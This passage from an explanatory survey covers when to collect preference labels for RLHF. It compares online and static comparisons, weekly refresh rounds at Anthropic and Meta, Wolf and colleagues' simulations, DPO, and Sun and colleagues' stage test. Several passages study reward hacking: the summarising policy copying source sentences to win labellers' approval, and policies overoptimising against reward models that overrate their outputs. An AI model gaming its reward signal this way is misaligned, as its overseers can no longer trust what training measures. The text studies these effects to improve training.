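where N₀ is the opening batch, N is the label budget and E is the total number of episodes, 2 million. The labelling rate falls steadily to zero. Of the labels that follow the opening batch, 19% fall due in the first tenth of training, 75% in the first half and 6% in the last quarter. The annealing schedule that Ibarz and colleagues used for Atari gives 29%, 75% and 11%. The software paused the policy whenever labels fell behind schedule, and retrained the reward model 19 times during the run.

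Fresh labels helped on only some tasks. For continuing a story in a happy or vividly descriptive style, 5,000 labels were enough, and people liked the offline and online policies about equally. For summaries, with 60,000 labels, people preferred the online policy's version for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, though the paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks needed little data because a pre-trained model can learn to recognise sentiment from very few examples.

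These percentages are uncertain because results vary between training runs, and the team could not afford to repeat the runs with human labels. On the Reddit posts, a policy trained with 60,000 online labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time, which is hard to explain except by chance.

Online collection also made it harder to check the labels. The summarising policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and the labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The team did not notice this in time, and by the time it identified a poor labeller, it had already trained the reward model on some of that person's answers.

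They therefore recommended a compromise. The team collects a batch of labels, trains the reward model, freezes it while the policy trains, and then collects the next batch on the new policy. The labels go somewhat out of date during each round, but the team has time to check them before using them.

### Refreshing the labels every week

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how the AI company Anthropic worked in rounds of roughly a week. In each round, crowd workers compared responses from the best policy so far. The team mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, trained new reward models on the mix, and used those models to train new policies.

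The aim was to improve the reward model at the top of its range, where it was least reliable because the early comparisons included few responses good enough to score that highly. Training pushes the policy towards high scores, so comparisons between the trained policy's responses supply the missing data. Since training also makes a policy's responses less varied, the team gave crowd workers several versions of the policy at once.

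Crowd workers clearly preferred the resulting assistant to an earlier one trained without the refreshed data. But the new assistant had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a fairer test with two policies trained on equal amounts of data:

- One learned from about 44,000 comparisons, mostly between responses from initial models that had not yet trained on human preferences.
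- The other learned from an even mixture of about 15,000 of those comparisons, 15,000 between responses that an early reward model had picked out of several candidates, and 15,000 between responses from the refreshed policies.

Crowd workers clearly preferred the second policy. This is strong evidence for spreading a labeling budget over several versions of a model, because real people gave the labels and only the labels' source differed. We can't tell from this comparison which mixture of versions is best, or how much of the gain came from picking the best of several responses, an easier step that needs no new policy.

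The final reward model predicted people's choices 74% of the time for the initial models' responses, 70% for the picked responses and 67% for the refreshed policies' responses. Better responses were harder for it to tell apart, even though it was trained on all three kinds.

Bai and colleagues also estimated how long a policy can train on one batch of labels before the reward model becomes unreliable. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with the other. The two gave similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the reward model used for training gave higher scores. Any team can run this check without new labels, but it will miss mistakes that the two reward models share, because both learned from comparisons of the same old behaviour.

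Collecting more labels, even on a recent policy, can't supply examples that the question put to labellers leaves out. To study harmful behaviour, the team had crowd workers provoke the assistant and choose the *more* harmful response. The labels showed the policy what to avoid, but after the first exchange they gave no examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Some early policies recommended therapy to anyone who expressed even slight displeasure.

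Meta worked the same way on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports more than a million comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches. Meta generated the responses with better versions of the chat model as these became available. Later batches were generally larger, the reverse of label annealing, because Meta had taken on more annotators and practice had made them faster. Annotators also marked far more pairs as "negligibly better" or "unsure" in later batches, once both responses were good.

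### Four rounds in simulation

Wolf and colleagues used small models and synthetic labels, so they could rerun the rounds with different choices, which a company training a large assistant can't do. Their prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a public set of 52,000 instructions for simulating this kind of training. The policy had 410 million parameters and had already learned from written answers. A reward model with 7 billion parameters acted as the labeller, and its scores counted as the truth.

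In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions and the labeller chose between them. A much smaller reward model, with 70 million parameters in most experiments, learned from these choices. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps on the reward model's scores. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds and repeated nearly every version eight times.

The first round ended in severe overoptimisation. At a KL divergence of about 200 from its starting point, the policy's true score fell below zero while its learned score stayed high. After four rounds, policies that restarted from the original model each time still had positive true scores at that distance. The gap between learned and true scores shrank with every round. But most versions improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

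Average scores did not show the whole problem. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distribution of learned scores with that of true scores. The two matched best while the policy's responses resembled those in the latest labels, and matched less well again as the policy moved further away. This happened in every round, and fastest in the first, so a new batch of labels supports only a limited amount of useful training.

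#### Fresh labels or simply more of them?

By the fourth round, a reward model trained on all the batches had 4,000 labels, compared with 1,000 in the first round, so some of its advantage must come from having more labels. But reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 labels also did far better than the first-round model, so labels on an optimised policy were more useful than the same number on the original one.

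Older labels were also still somewhat useful. A sample of 1,000 labels drawn from all the rounds did slightly better than the latest 1,000. But Wolf and colleagues did not try collecting all 4,000 labels on the original policy, so we can't tell how much collecting labels in four rounds helped compared with collecting one large early batch.

They also tried reusing old reward models instead of old labels, by averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score or averaging their network weights. With the smallest reward models, none of these clearly beat using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging scores and taking the lowest score both performed almost as well as pooling the labels.

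#### Why overoptimised policies don't recover

Every round also needs a policy to start from. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice, as an earlier section mentioned. The alternatives were to continue with the latest policy or to start part of the way back. For the partial step, Wolf and colleagues mixed the network weights:

new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × previous trained policy

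With η at 1, the policy simply continues. With η at 0, it goes back to the previous round's starting point.

Policies that continued from the latest version overoptimised again in the second round, and their average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. The reward models did not cause this, because the same way of sampling labels led to improvement in every round when the policy restarted. Mixing the weights gave steady improvement on average, but it did not fix the runs with the worst overoptimisation and did not reach the scores achieved by restarting.

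Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety. After long training, a policy gives almost all its probability to a few kinds of response, and reinforcement learning can strengthen only responses that the policy produces. If each training step samples 256 responses and the policy gives a good answer 10% of the time, about 26 of them are good, and a corrected reward model can reinforce them. A policy that gives a good answer once in 10,000 tries produces one only about every 39 steps.

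Two other features of the set-up may have made recovery harder. The KL penalty measured distance from the start of the current round, so it discouraged a policy carried over from the previous round from moving away from bad behaviour it had already learned, although the penalty was very small here. The new labels were also for pairs of responses from the same narrow policy, and such pairs are often too alike for the reward model to learn much from them.

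Here, too, a bad start persists, this time in a language model. A project can keep its early labels in the pool, where they remain useful, but it may have to discard the policy trained on them.

The rounds are also not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if training a policy on it, collecting new labels and retraining the reward model would leave it unchanged. By a known theorem, the rounds move steadily towards such a point if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model changes the policy's responses only slightly. Reinforcement learning doesn't meet that condition, since a small change in scores can lead to a very different best policy.

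### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Many developers now leave out the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on the labelled pairs themselves. It starts from the usual goal of maximising average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy, normally the policy at the start of training. For a given prompt, the policy that does this best gives response y the probability

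π(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where ref(y) is the reference policy's probability, r(y) is the reward and Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log[π(y)/ref(y)] + β log Z

So every policy corresponds to a reward, which is high for responses that have become more likely than they were under the reference policy. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z cancels in the subtraction. If people preferred A to B, the cross-entropy loss for that pair becomes

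loss = −log σ(β log[π(A)/ref(A)] − β log[π(B)/ref(B)])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training makes A twice as likely and B half as likely, the bracket equals 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626.

With a reward model, the policy can generate new responses between batches of labels and learn from their estimated scores. In plain DPO, it learns only from labelled pairs, so it gets no feedback on its own responses if other models wrote those pairs. Developers can address this by sampling new pairs from the current policy before each round of labelling and training.

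### When old comparisons work better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, tested whether the new pairs are worth collecting. Their static data were about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses by many language models. For fresh data, the model in training wrote two responses to each of the same prompts. A small AI labeller called PairRM chose the better response in every pair, so both kinds of data reflected the same preferences.

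The experiments trained three models for two rounds, with every combination of static and fresh data. Llama 3 had already been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, while Zephyr and Phi-2 had been trained only on written examples. The table shows the percentage of 805 test prompts on which an AI judge preferred each model's answer to GPT-4's, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

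| First round | Second round | Llama 3 (8B) | Zephyr (7B) | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| static | none | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| fresh | none | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| static | static | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| static | fresh | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| fresh | static | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| fresh | fresh | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, fresh data raised Llama 3's score three times as much as static data did, but it raised Zephyr's less than half as much. The most useful result for timing comes from Zephyr's second round, where static data followed by fresh data brought the score to 33.3%, compared with 22.2% for the reverse order.

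Phi-2 did slightly better with static data throughout, and so did two other models, Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) and Pythia (6.9 billion). Their scores were so low that the differences mean little. A win rate of 5% on 805 prompts has a standard error of nearly 0.8 percentage points, and several of the differences are smaller than that.

#### Two stages of alignment

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. A weak model is in the "preference injection" stage. It rarely writes responses that people would like, so it learns little from comparisons between them and needs varied examples from elsewhere. A stronger model is in the "preference fine-tuning" stage, where it benefits more from comparisons between good responses, which it can now write itself.

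To check that variety and quality were responsible, they trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama 3. These pairs were higher in quality but less varied than the static pairs, and they were not fresh for Zephyr. In the first round, the Llama 3 pairs raised Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for static data and 5.6 for fresh data. After a first round on static data, they raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for static data and 12.5 for fresh data.

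The results are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it. The Llama pairs differed from the static pairs in both variety and quality, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and it used only one model. Fresh data also kept a lead of about 4 points in the second round, which may mean that comparisons of a model's own responses have an added benefit.

The static pairs may help a weak language model the way demonstrations help an Atari policy, by showing it good behaviour that it wouldn't have found by itself. If so, the finding is consistent with the robot and Atari results, where labelling an early policy's behaviour was also a poor use of people's time.

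#### A test for the stage

Sun and colleagues propose a test to run before choosing the next batch:

1. For each of a set of prompts, take two responses from the current model and two from the static data.
2. Have the labeller compare each of the model's responses with each static one, which makes four comparisons per prompt.
3. If the static responses win more than half of all the comparisons, train on static data. Otherwise, train on fresh data.

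The reasoning behind it starts from a hypothetical ideal model that always gives a higher probability to the response the labeller prefers. The best training pairs would come from this model. Nobody can sample from it, but the source whose responses win more comparisons is probably closer to it.

Before the first round, the models' own responses won 62% of comparisons for Llama 3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. (The paper's formula for this score swaps the two sides, but its results make sense only if the score is read as it is here.) After a round of static data, Zephyr's share rose to 66% and, as expected, fresh data became the better choice. The test picked the better kind of data in 14 of 15 cases, covering five models with three starting points each, although the difference was sometimes tiny.

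The test's wrong prediction came after Zephyr had trained on fresh data. Zephyr's responses won 58% of comparisons judged by PairRM, yet static data then helped more. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of the fresh responses, which beat the static ones only 46% of the time in a separate comparison judged by GPT-4. The test is therefore only as reliable as its labeller, and the same model can be in different stages according to different labellers.

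A worse failure occurred with SLiC-HF, another method that trains directly on comparisons. After a round of training on static data, Llama 3's responses won 66% of comparisons, which meant choosing fresh data under the test. Training on the fresh data cut the model's score from 28.9% to 12.7%. The test only compares two sources of responses, so it can't be used to predict whether training will be stable.

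Sun and colleagues ran the test with an AI labeller on 2,000 prompts, and estimate that it took 3.2% as much computation as one pass through the training data. Human answers to 8,000 comparisons would be expensive, but a smaller test may be enough. One comparison on each of 200 prompts gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to tell 62% from 50%.

### Studies in which fresh data wins

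Other comparisons of fresh and static pairs have favoured fresh ones. *LIONs* (2024) found that 10,000 fresh comparisons did about as well on chat tests as 100,000 static ones, though they helped little on tests of knowledge. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) trained Llama 3 models as counsellors. The smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, did consistently better with fresh pairs. With fresh pairs, the larger model only matched the peak performance of static training, but its performance was steadier. Both static runs improved and then declined, which is a common sign of overoptimisation.

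These results conflict less with Sun and colleagues' than they seem to. The fresh round in *LIONs* started from a model that had trained on 10,000 static comparisons, and static data followed by fresh data was also the order that worked best for Zephyr. The counselling study used models from the Llama 3 family, for which Sun and colleagues also found fresh data better. The results disagree mainly on weaker models, where the differences are hardest to measure.

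*CroCo* (2026) reports a clearer exception. Training on a fixed set of comparisons improved the model by about 0.6 on the paper's scale within 200 steps. With fresh comparisons throughout training, the model stayed within 0.2 of its starting score. The same reward model labelled the comparisons in both cases. The paper's explanation is that continual labelling lets the policy learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates, whereas a fixed set limits this because the reward model never scores the policy's later responses.

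That points to a difference from the earlier experiments with human labels. When Anthropic's crowd workers judged a new policy, they could mark down a fault that the old reward model had rewarded, and the next reward model could learn from it. A fixed reward model repeats its own mistakes when it labels the new policy's responses, so its labels can't reveal those mistakes, however many responses it judges.

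### Practice in 2026

Developers still generally assume that comparisons should use outputs from a recent version of the model in training. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert says this need is poorly documented. His evidence is partly indirect, drawn from the repeated rounds in early reports on Claude and Llama 2. Outside researchers can't easily check the assumption, because as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected the data.

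Sun and colleagues also cite a precedent from outside preference learning, Qwen3, a 2025 model family whose developers trained first on other models' responses and then on the model's own. They did this to improve reasoning, so it supports using the same order in preference learning only by analogy.

The limiting factor for human labels is often the team's readiness. Lambert says teams hope to see the data improve their model by the fourth or fifth week of a six-week contract. A team without a working training process may see no improvement, and then has to spend the remaining weeks collecting comparisons on a model it doesn't trust. The labels also go stale if the team can't use them promptly. An inexperienced team could therefore benefit from practising on public comparisons before signing a contract.

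Some projects don't depend on the vendor's schedule. A chat product can show users two responses and record which one they choose. This gives a continuing supply of comparisons on the version in use, although not every developer trains on them. For mathematics or instructions with checkable rules, software can mark the correct response as the better one. Many new teams use AI labellers or ready-made reward models instead of human labels.

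The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) lists one public dataset with roughly a million AI-labelled comparisons, about as many as Meta collected from people in 14 weeks. Lambert's 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* still lists the balance between human and AI feedback, and the role of on-policy comparisons, among the field's open questions.

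### What cheap labels leave unsolved

An AI labeller largely removes two parts of the timing problem. It answers almost at once, so there is little label lag, and a developer can afford to label outputs from every new version of the policy instead of saving labels for later.

Generating the responses still takes computing time. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the model had to write more than 120,000 responses for a fresh round before training could start, which they describe as a major bottleneck.

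The order of the data matters even when labels are easy to get. PairRM could label as many of Zephyr's responses as the researchers wanted, but Zephyr still did much better when static data came first. Similarly, Wolf and colleagues' labeller was right by definition and answered immediately, yet the overoptimised policies didn't recover.

The AI labeller can also go out of date. Developers often train it on people's judgements of older models' responses, so on a new model's responses it has to extrapolate what people would prefer, just as a reward model does. People's preferences also change, which Lambert points out is a problem for any plan to collect a label once and train on it repeatedly.

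Human labels are then most useful for checking and updating the labeller, and developers again have to decide when to collect them. The earlier check for an outdated reward model works here too. If the labeller agrees with people less often on the latest version's responses, while people agree with each other as often as before, the labeller probably needs new human labels.
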